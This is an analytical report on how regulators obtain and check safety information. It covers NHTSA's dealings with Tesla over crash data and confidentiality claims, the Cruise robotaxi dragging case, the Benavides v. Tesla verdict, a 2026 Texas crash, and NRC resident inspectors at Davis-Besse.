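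Tesla must supply metadata for every document, including its original creation date, authors and modification history. NHTSA could then see whether a safety assessment existed before Tesla released an update or was written after a crash. This is especially useful for a 2024 change, when Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks what led to that decision and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers.

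NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". It asks whether each one accurately describes the system as designed and as it performs in tests or on the road. Tesla therefore has to compare these statements with its own test results, and it could face penalties if it doesn't answer completely and accurately.

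In the letter, NHTSA even demands monthly mileage, which it had refused in May to add to the Standing General Order. Tesla must break the miles down by vehicle model and driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA could use these figures to calculate crash rates, as long as Tesla can also find the crashes. The public will see the mileage only if Tesla does not claim it as confidential, or if NHTSA rejects the claim.

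All the answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the requests for the raw crash records and for the papers behind "Radar Saves Us". Tesla said it needed longer to locate and compile the material, which is believable, particularly since it has said it can't identify such crashes uniformly. The extension meant that the most revealing material would arrive last, on 23 September at the earliest. NHTSA does not seem to have published any findings since then.

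Such delays are common. In a related investigation of FSD (PE25012), NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that the agency gave Tesla more time in February, a month after the original due date.

### 93 reports, then 49

Changing how a company searches its files can alter the evidence as much as a gap in its data can. In early 2025 NHTSA began investigating Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that lets owners move a nearby car with a smartphone app (PE24033). In March 2025 Tesla searched its files for complaints and reports relevant to the investigation, and it ran the search again in November. Tesla's summary sheet (2025) gives both sets of results.

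| Category | Search of 28 March 2025 | Search of 10 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 76 | 61 |
| Field reports | 36 | 10 |
| Service visits | 41 | 14 |
| Complaints that owners sent to NHTSA | 4 | 4 |
| Property damage claims | 93 reports on 47 cars | 49 reports on 35 cars |

Tesla does not explain on the sheet why the counts fell. Duplicates could account for some of the drop, since the first search found about two property damage reports per car and the second found 1.4. But removing duplicates would not reduce the number of cars, and at least 12 cars no longer appeared in the results. If the second search also covered the seven months since the first, it should have found more incidents. Tesla may have had a legitimate reason to narrow its criteria, such as excluding collisions unrelated to the feature. NHTSA would need the exact terms of both searches and the reports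 that dropped out to check this.

Both searches found no reports of injury or death, no arbitration and no lawsuits. Among the categories with any entries, only the one that NHTSA can count for itself had the same count in both searches. This doesn't prove that the other figures are wrong, but it illustrates how much they depend on who writes the search.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 after Tesla updated the software. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency had reports of about 100 crashes. Most were low-speed collisions with objects such as parked vehicles, gates or garage doors. None caused a death or injury, set off an air bag or led to a vehicle being towed.

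These findings also weaken the suspicion that Tesla failed to report Smart Summon crashes it should have reported. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, had noted that Tesla had reported none under the Standing General Order when the investigation opened. If the feature counts as a Level 2 system, Tesla would generally not have had to report crashes this minor.

### How a claim of confidentiality works

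On the crash form, a company can claim confidentiality only for the narrative and two other fields. When it answers an information request, it can claim confidentiality for any part of the answer. To do so, it must send NHTSA a complete version and a redacted public version, along with a letter of justification and a signed certificate. The agency's Office of the Chief Counsel handles the claim.

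The legal test comes from an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court also rejected an older requirement that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A company that consistently keeps such information private therefore has a fairly strong case for confidentiality, even if its competitors publish the same kind of information.

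In practice, NHTSA withholds material from the public once a company claims it is confidential, before anyone has decided whether the claim is justified. In June 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for all its answers to NHTSA's questions about the safety of its planned robotaxis, including in poor weather. According to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025), NHTSA responded that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies "label as confidential". Two months later NHTSA put a one-paragraph memo, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), in the public file of the visibility investigation. The memo explains that no public version of Tesla's latest answer exists because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

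Tesla made its fullest case for secrecy in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), filed in the late-reports audit. It argued that its answer would reveal how its software works, what data its cars capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. Competitors, it said, could use this to improve their own products and investigations without paying for the work. Tesla also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand, and said NHTSA has a long history of keeping such material private. The answer included full vehicle identification numbers, which could identify owners. Tesla asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity".

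The argument about competitors is reasonable for a detailed description of Tesla's data systems, which rivals would probably want to see. The identification numbers are a much weaker reason for secrecy, because NHTSA can mask them, as it already does in the crash data it publishes. The fear of a smear is the weakest argument, because it could apply to any record that makes a company look bad, including an accurate one. It is also hard to see why a list of server outages from 2022 should still be secret in 2050.

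Tesla uses much the same text to request confidentiality for very different material. It repeated the arguments about software and competitors when it sent NHTSA data on 22 reported crashes in December 2025, and again when it sent data on eight more in March 2026 (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). The letters show that NHTSA asks for the data behind some crash reports and that it received the data within two weeks both times. They don't show what the data contained.

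The Washington Post sued NHTSA for records of crashes involving Autopilot and FSD, and Tesla asked the judge to keep them sealed, according to CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes*.

### The 17 robotaxi narratives

For most of a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to withhold all its crash narratives, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published theirs. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its old reports without the confidentiality claim. They covered 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each one, and the crashes fall into five groups.

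| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 | A scooter that touched the back of the car at a red light; a turning bus; drivers rolling into the back of a stopped car |
| The robotaxi hit a fixed or parked object while the software was driving | 5 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into an object | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at 9 mph |
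| A dog ran into the road | 1 | The car braked and steered away but still touched the dog, which ran off |
| A tyre burst on uneven pavement | 1 | The car hit a kerb while it was pulling over |

The robotaxi was standing still in six of the eight crashes in which somebody else hit it. In the only crash that led to hospital treatment, an SUV rear-ended the robotaxi as it crept forward at 2 miles an hour while giving way. Electrek, which had often criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault.

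The narratives also suggest that the software had trouble with small or awkward obstacles. In all five collisions with fixed or parked objects, the car was moving at low speed, and in two it was reversing. In both remote-operator crashes, the safety monitor had asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove the car into something. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other robotaxi companies typically advise the software rather than drive the car.

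Without the narratives, the rest of the form could mislead readers in either direction. Tesla recorded the automated system as engaged in all 17 crashes, including two in which a remote operator was steering at impact, which is consistent with the order's 30-second window. But a reader who saw only "fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury" would naturally have blamed the software, and might also have blamed it when an inattentive driver rolled into a stationary robotaxi.

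### What public readers could add

NHTSA had the full text from the start, but the release let other people use it. Residents of Austin could find out that people were driving some of the robotaxis remotely, and that two of these drivers had crashed. Researchers could sort Tesla's crashes by cause and compare them with Waymo's. State officials also gained access, since NHTSA doesn't give them confidential narratives.

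Publication also lets witnesses check the company's account. The SUV driver, the pedicab rider and the bus driver were all present at crashes that Tesla describes, and could object if a published narrative was wrong. Electrek and Engadget report no such objections.

The public still had only Tesla's account of what happened. People could learn that a robotaxi touched a metal chain at 6 miles an hour, but they would need the video and the software's log to learn whether its cameras detected the chain.

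Secrecy seems to have hurt Tesla more than it helped here. For months, critics could cite the number of crashes, while Tesla's supporters had no public evidence that other drivers had caused many of them. The release also weakens Tesla's claim that it needs permanent confidentiality, at least for narratives, because the company gave it up within a year.

The release did not cover the much larger fleet of privately owned Teslas with Level 2 systems. Senators Markey and Blumenthal were still objecting to Tesla's redactions in June, a month later. The same problem came up in October after a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla told NHTSA driver assistance was engaged but redacted its report. The public therefore knows the system was on but has no account from Tesla of what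 it did. Relatives can sometimes get the records by suing, as the Benavides family did after a death in Florida.

The case for publishing these narratives is stronger than it was for the robotaxis, because deaths are at stake and the coded fields can't show what the car and the driver each did in the last few seconds before a Level 2 crash. A company can usually describe what a car did without explaining how its software works, and robotaxi operators do so routinely. That holds even if, as Tesla might argue, such a description reveals more about its software than an account of a bus scraping a parked car.

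### An answer under oath that the public can't read

The latest dispute is about a safety certificate. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA opened an audit (AQ26002) the same day. The US government doesn't approve car designs in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. The agency said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certificate, including any decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

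Tesla says the Cybercab already complies with NHTSA's standards and so needs no exemption, which would limit how many it could build, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Many of the standards assume that a car has a driver, and Tesla may argue that they don't apply to a car without one. NHTSA is rewriting several of them for automated vehicles, but it insists that the existing versions remain in force until it finishes.

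On 10 September NHTSA followed up with a Special Order requiring Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, presents this as a sharp escalation and notes that the penalties could reach $139 million. The letters about late crash reports carried the same maximum penalty, so the oath is the more significant addition. It should make Tesla's staff more careful about what they assert, though it doesn't give NHTSA any new records.

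One of NHTSA's questions concerns a standard that requires the driver to operate the brakes "by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab doesn't have. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, the certified vehicle might differ in an important way from the one that carries passengers.

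Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but Rivers found that the public version is a single sentence in which the company claims the entire file as confidential business information. Test results and engineering drawings may well deserve protection. But Tesla's reasons for thinking that a brake-pedal rule doesn't apply to a car without pedals are a legal argument, and it is hard to see what a competitor could gain from it, except perhaps a way to certify a similar car.

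## What have recordings shown when they were compared with a company's account?

Hardly anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA can compare Tesla's redacted crash reports with the data behind them. But outsiders have been able to check a company's account against recordings in three crashes that made the news. In San Francisco, a robotaxi company's own video contradicted what the company was telling reporters. In Florida, lawyers found crash data that Tesla had said it didn't have. In Texas, the data supported Tesla's account over that of a Tesla driver.

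### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had stepped into a San Francisco crossing against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. But its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour.

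Cruise and GM later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what Cruise's staff had told the authorities. The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024), and most of what the public knows about how the company handled the video comes from that report.

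The police could have impounded the robotaxi that night, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. The video ended before the dragging, so only Cruise had the car's full recording. Cruise's staff made a slowed-down version of the video for reporters and two shorter cuts. One cut, which the chief executive wanted, lasted four seconds and showed only the Nissan hitting the woman.

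The full video ran for 45 seconds, combined nine cameras and included the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28. By then some employees had learned of the dragging from other records. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood on the street. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from data sent by the car that it had moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. He posted this in a 77-person chat channel, and managers discussed it at two meetings before the normal workday began.

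Cruise then briefed reporters, regulators and other officials, mostly on 3 October. The table lists the main audiences.

| Audience | What Cruise first told or showed it | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The car stopped immediately after hitting her; a video that ended before the car reached her | Cruise decided not to show it to them |
| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging; a video that cut out before it | Cruise sent the file on 3 October, less than three hours after the meeting |
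| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | A summary without the dragging; the two sides dispute what the video showed | Cruise sent the file on 13 October |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, played twice over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging | Cruise played it in a meeting on 3 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, played up to six times | They watched it in a meeting on 3 October |
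| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the file on 19 October, the deadline the CPUC had set |

Cruise's statement to reporters began as an honest mistake. Its press team wrote at 12:16 a.m., before learning about the dragging, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". But the team was still giving reporters that statement in the afternoon, hours after senior managers had discussed the dragging and decided not to change it. The vice president for communications argued that Cruise had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press". When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to answer. It acknowledged the dragging publicly on 24 October.

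Cruise had reason to object to early news stories, which blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident, and to the fire department's statement, which didn't mention the Nissan. The 14-second video proved that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and the police later named the Nissan's driver as most at fault. But Cruise's recordings also contradicted its account of what happened after that first collision. Quinn Emanuel concluded that managers had become so fixed on correcting the early stories that they left this part out.

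### Which footage did the DMV see?

Cruise met the DMV at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October, with some people attending in person and the rest online. The engineer who had spotted the dragging shared his screen to play a video from his home computer.

The DMV later wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise never disclosed any further movement. It said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered which video they had shown said that it was the full one, but that the connection had made it freeze or go blank. One employee who attended agreed with the DMV.

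The evidence is mixed on whether the DMV saw the full video at the first meeting. The playback history on the engineer's computer listed only the full video, and he sent a colleague an apology for "the bandwidth issues" as the meeting ended. On 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation, an official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full video. But Cruise's agenda for the first meeting linked to a 12-second clip, and there is no mention of a bad connection in its notes of the meeting. Cruise examined the engineer's computer and could establish that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but not what he had played.

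Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the DMV's staff quite possibly couldn't see the dragging. This is the most plausible reading because it doesn't require either side to be lying. It isn't much of a defence, though, because nobody from Cruise described the dragging in words, and two employees told the lawyers they had heard that a colleague was relieved afterwards that the DMV hadn't noticed it.

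### Why playing a video is not the same as handing it over

Cruise's staff described their approach as letting the video "speak for itself" and waiting for questions. The same engineer presented the same video at several meetings that day, and what the officials learned depended on how the playback went. In the NHTSA meeting, the picture kept freezing. The engineer paused after the first impact to take questions and never restarted the video, so NHTSA's officials left without knowing about the dragging. In the afternoon meeting with the city, the connection worked. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked to rewatch the video. After several more viewings, the officials understood what had happened. Two of the Cruise employees in that meeting were seeing the full video for the first time, and they were also shocked.

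An agency that has the video file can slow it down, replay it and show it to a specialist who missed the meeting. NHTSA's staff found the dragging by watching the copy Cruise had sent them, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. Sending a file also creates evidence of what the agency received. NHTSA's receipt of the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October is undisputed, but nobody can prove what the DMV saw two hours earlier.

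A company can still choose which file to send, so the wording of the request matters. On 10 October the DMV asked for all nine camera views, from a minute before the collision until the police told Cruise to disable the car. Three days later, Cruise screened a nine-minute compilation from six cameras instead of sending a file. The compilation left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Cruise handed over the 45-second video only after the DMV objected. Because the DMV's letter had specified the number of cameras, its staff could see at once that some were missing.

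### The crash report and the penalties

Cruise's written account to NHTSA did it more legal damage than anything it said in the meetings. The version of the Standing General Order then in force required a first report within a day and a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and, 57 minutes later, filed a report that left out the dragging.

The paralegal who drafted the report told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging. But a deputy general counsel had to approve the draft, and she had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to notes from that morning. A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues for news about the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told NHTSA there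 were no updates. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to.

The penalties arrived over about a year:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. It gave two reasons: the car's behaviour around a pedestrian, and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement.
- The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Its analyst swore that Cruise had never offered her the video by phone, while Cruise's employee insisted that he had. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final sum as $112,500.
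- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, under a consent order, for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise in November 2024 with giving NHTSA a false record. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company keeps certain promises. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, for three years Cruise must cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Cruise also admitted the charge that it had provided the record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation".

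That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The law firm reasoned that a company hiding the dragging would be very unlikely to send the video to NHTSA and play it for city officials on the same day. This is a fair point about the meetings, but it doesn't explain why lawyers who knew about the dragging approved a report that omitted it. However, a company may admit to a charge mainly to avoid a trial. Prosecutors did not treat sharing the accurate video as a correction of the inaccurate report.

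The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, and losing the permit surely cost Cruise more. The company stopped driverless service in every city, recalled the software in 950 cars and cut its workforce by 24% in December 2023. Even if Cruise had told the DMV on 3 October about the dragging, it might still have lost its permit, because the DMV had also found the cars unsafe around pedestrians.

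### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida case, the decisive record took five years to come out. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Carrier Management, 2026).

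Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video, event data and the messages between its computers into a single file, called a collision snapshot. It uploaded the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Electrek (2025), which is very critical of Tesla, reconstructed this sequence from the trial transcript. The upload was routine. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a crashed Tesla "phones home" with data such as whether Autopilot was on.

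Tesla therefore had the snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol had the wrecked car's computers, which still held traces of it, but needed help to read those traces. An investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a thumb drive for him. The investigator testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and their lawyers asked Tesla for the snapshot. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla said it had reviewed its indexes and stored files and concluded that the car never sent the snapshot, so it had nothing to produce. Tesla also said it had no access to the car's computers because it understood that the highway patrol had them. The lawyers complained to a magistrate judge in March 2024 that Tesla was holding back data, and prepared to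 go to trial without the snapshot.

That summer they got the computers from the highway patrol and looked for someone who could read them. They hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas as a hobby. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes the Washington Post's account of what followed. The hacker opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and within minutes found crash data that the car had marked for deletion, as well as confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

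Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla said it made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused it of hiding or losing evidence.

Tesla's explanation is possible. The company has told NHTSA that poor labels stop it from reliably finding crashes that involve FSD, and a search of badly indexed files can miss something important. But Tesla had concluded that the car never sent the file, not just that a search had failed to find it, and data in the car's own memory contradicted that conclusion. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the cause was carelessness or concealment. Either way, the family would have gone to trial without the data.

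In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Nobody can say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, because the jurors also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot and may have punished the company partly for what they had learned about its search for evidence.

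Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed in support of Tesla, and the Chamber lists the case as pending.

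Some coverage has made Tesla's conduct in the case look worse than the record supports. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. That sanction seems to belong to a different lawsuit, because Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* describes it as part of a case about a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala.

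### Katy, Texas, June 2026

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported four days later that the driver had told the sheriff's office he was using Tesla's self-driving technology. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he said he had passed out while using Autopilot.

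Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, gave a different account on X on 22 June. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 miles an hour, and that the pedal was still down after the crash. The driver and Tesla each had a strong interest in blaming the other, and the public had to rely on Elluswamy's description of Tesla's data.

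On 15 July the NTSB published its preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Electronic data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 30. Engadget noted in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that these findings match Elluswamy's post. The driver was right that he had switched the system on, but he either left out that he had pressed the accelerator or didn't remember it.

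The NTSB's finding is much stronger evidence than the post because the agency doesn't sell cars. The finding is not entirely independent of Tesla, which is a party to the investigation, and the agency hasn't said who decoded the data. But security cameras also recorded the car's path, so investigators don't depend on the vehicle's data alone.

Several headlines went further than the NTSB, which has not determined the probable cause of the crash. The agency wrote that the driver "overrode" FSD. Engadget reported that the driver disabled it, which may not be the same thing. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but it went straight on. The preliminary findings don't establish whether the software was still trying to steer at that point.

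They also don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He might have passed out and slumped with his foot on the accelerator, in which case both his account and the data would be accurate. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which might suggest that he wanted the car to go faster. He faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings*.

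An executive publicly described this car's data within three days of the crash. In the Benavides case, Tesla denied for years that it had the data. After the Florida highway-median crash reported in October 2026, it redacted its account. Tesla may have had good reasons for each decision, and its systems have presumably improved since 2019. But if a company can publish favourable data at once and withhold the rest, the public will get a flattering picture even if every published figure is accurate. An agency can correct for this only by obtaining the data in unfavourable cases too.

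### What the three cases have in common

In each case the company had the crucial data before any investigator did, and someone had to ask for it. How long it took to get the data depended on who asked. NHTSA asked Cruise for video the morning after the crash and had it that afternoon. Benavides's family had no regulatory powers, and the company they were suing said the file didn't exist. They got the data after five years.

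It also mattered that someone outside the company had a copy of the evidence or could access the original. The highway patrol had kept the Florida car's computers in storage, and the NTSB could use data recovered from the Texas car. The San Francisco police let Cruise keep the robotaxi in exchange for a 14-second clip. If they had impounded it, investigators might have been able to get the full video without relying on Cruise.

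The vehicle data were good evidence of what the machines had done, such as whether the robotaxi moved again or how far the Texas driver pressed the pedal, but much weaker evidence of what people knew or intended. In the Cruise case, that evidence came from chat messages, meeting notes and interviews. Video alone would have shown a regulator that the car dragged the woman, but not that a lawyer had called the dragging the biggest issue before the company left it out of its report.

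The data contradicted the company in two of these three cases, but three cases like these can't show how often companies' accounts are wrong. They became famous because someone had died or been severely injured and because people were already arguing about who was to blame. Most crash reports describe minor collisions, and nobody outside the companies has systematically compared those reports with video.

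NHTSA could estimate how many reports contain misleading narratives by choosing reports at random and asking for the recordings. If it checked 100 and found none, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all reports were misleading. This assumes that the recordings themselves aren't misleading, as Volkswagen's diesel emissions data were.

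## How much do inspectors stationed on site find out?

Investigators in the crash cases had to ask for the records after something had gone wrong, but at American nuclear plants the regulator's own employees are already on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each one. It has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, according to its description of the programme. Resident inspectors were stationed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, during the years when acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor.

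### Why the NRC moved inspectors into the plants

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors worked from regional offices and visited an operating reactor about twice a month, for two to five days. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) notes that these inspectors spent only about a fifth of their time on site watching people work and the rest reading documents. Most of what the NRC knew about a plant therefore came from the plant's own records.

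A trial from 1974 to 1976 placed inspectors near clusters of reactors, and the NRC found that these inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better. In 1977 it approved full-time inspectors at individual sites, which would cost an estimated 30% more than the old system. It rejected round-the-clock inspection because that would cost much more and add little benefit.

The first resident inspectors arrived in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and four months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to station at least two inspectors at most sites instead of one. The additional inspectors were mainly to check for themselves whether the plant's equipment and work matched its records. By 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

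The early resident inspectors spent about 53% of their working time on inspection, compared with 25% for regional inspectors. The residents' share could have been higher if some of them had not spent more than 15% of their time collecting mail from post offices up to 25 miles away.

Two regulations support the residents' work. The first, 10 CFR 50.70, applies to every licensee, meaning a company that the NRC allows to operate under set conditions. The licensee must open its records, premises and activities to inspection and give the residents an office. Once they have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, it must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

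The other regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information that a licensee gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A licensee can therefore break the rule by leaving out material facts, even if everything it says is true.

### From a pump test to a grade

Suppose a plant is due to test an emergency cooling pump on Tuesday. The resident inspector starts in the control room, where the operators' logbook shows that the pump was out of service over the weekend. She then checks the plant's corrective action file, which lists faults and what staff are doing about them, and finds a report of a worn bearing.

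At the test, the inspector first checks that staff have calibrated the instruments. She watches the whole procedure and repeats the calculation that turns the readings into a pass or a fail. Afterwards, she makes sure the valves are back in the right positions.

The plant also reports performance indicators to the NRC, such as how many hours important systems were unavailable. The resident can compare these with the logbook. If the plant reported that the pump was out of service for 40 hours and the logbook shows 60, she can ask the shift manager about it the same day.

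When an inspector finds a problem, the NRC first decides whether it is more than minor, and minor problems generally stay out of the inspection report. The NRC grades the rest by risk, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Green means very low risk, and white, yellow and red mean progressively higher risk. The plant normally deals with a green finding through its own fault list, and inspectors check some of the repairs. A worse grade brings extra inspections, and the NRC can also fine a plant or order it to shut down.

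Resident inspectors can examine only a sample of what goes on at a plant. Staff typically write several hundred fault reports a month, and the inspectors examine those that seem most important for safety.

### A hole in the reactor lid

The fuel at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton lid, called the vessel head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and boils away, it leaves dry acid crystals that do little harm, but acid that stays wet can corrode carbon steel at up to 4 inches a year.

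In March 2002 a cracked nozzle, one of 69 tubes that pass through the head, tipped sideways while workers were repairing it. The head should have held it in place, but acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through more than 6 inches of steel, down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

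An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone on unnoticed for at least four years. The plant's records contained plenty of signs of it, and the NRC knew about most of them.

| Record | What it showed | Why it raised no alarm at the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Leak measurements | After a repair in 1999, 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute were still leaking from an unknown source, up from about 0.06 before mid-1998 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
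| Maintenance of the air coolers | Staff cleaned acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001; they had seldom needed cleaning before | The company had made the cleaning routine |
| Filters in the radiation monitors | Acid clogged them hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002, and they also collected rust | Inspectors thought the company was working hard to find the cause |
| Photographs from April 2000 | Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | The residents did not recall seeing them, and expected the company to clean the head |

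A company official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. That resident told GAO he had no reason to doubt this but would not have known what the rust meant. The other resident thought he had quite possibly read the report that contained them. The company's work orders recorded that staff had then cleaned the head, but staff had in fact left much of the acid in place. The raw record was wrong, and the residents could have discovered the error only by looking at the head.

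Reviewers disagree about what the residents passed on. GAO wrote that a resident told regional officials about conditions at the plant. But NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) found that the senior resident knew of deposits on the head in 2000 and didn't tell his supervisor or follow up on them. Both accounts could be right if he reported the leakage and the clogged filters but not the deposits.

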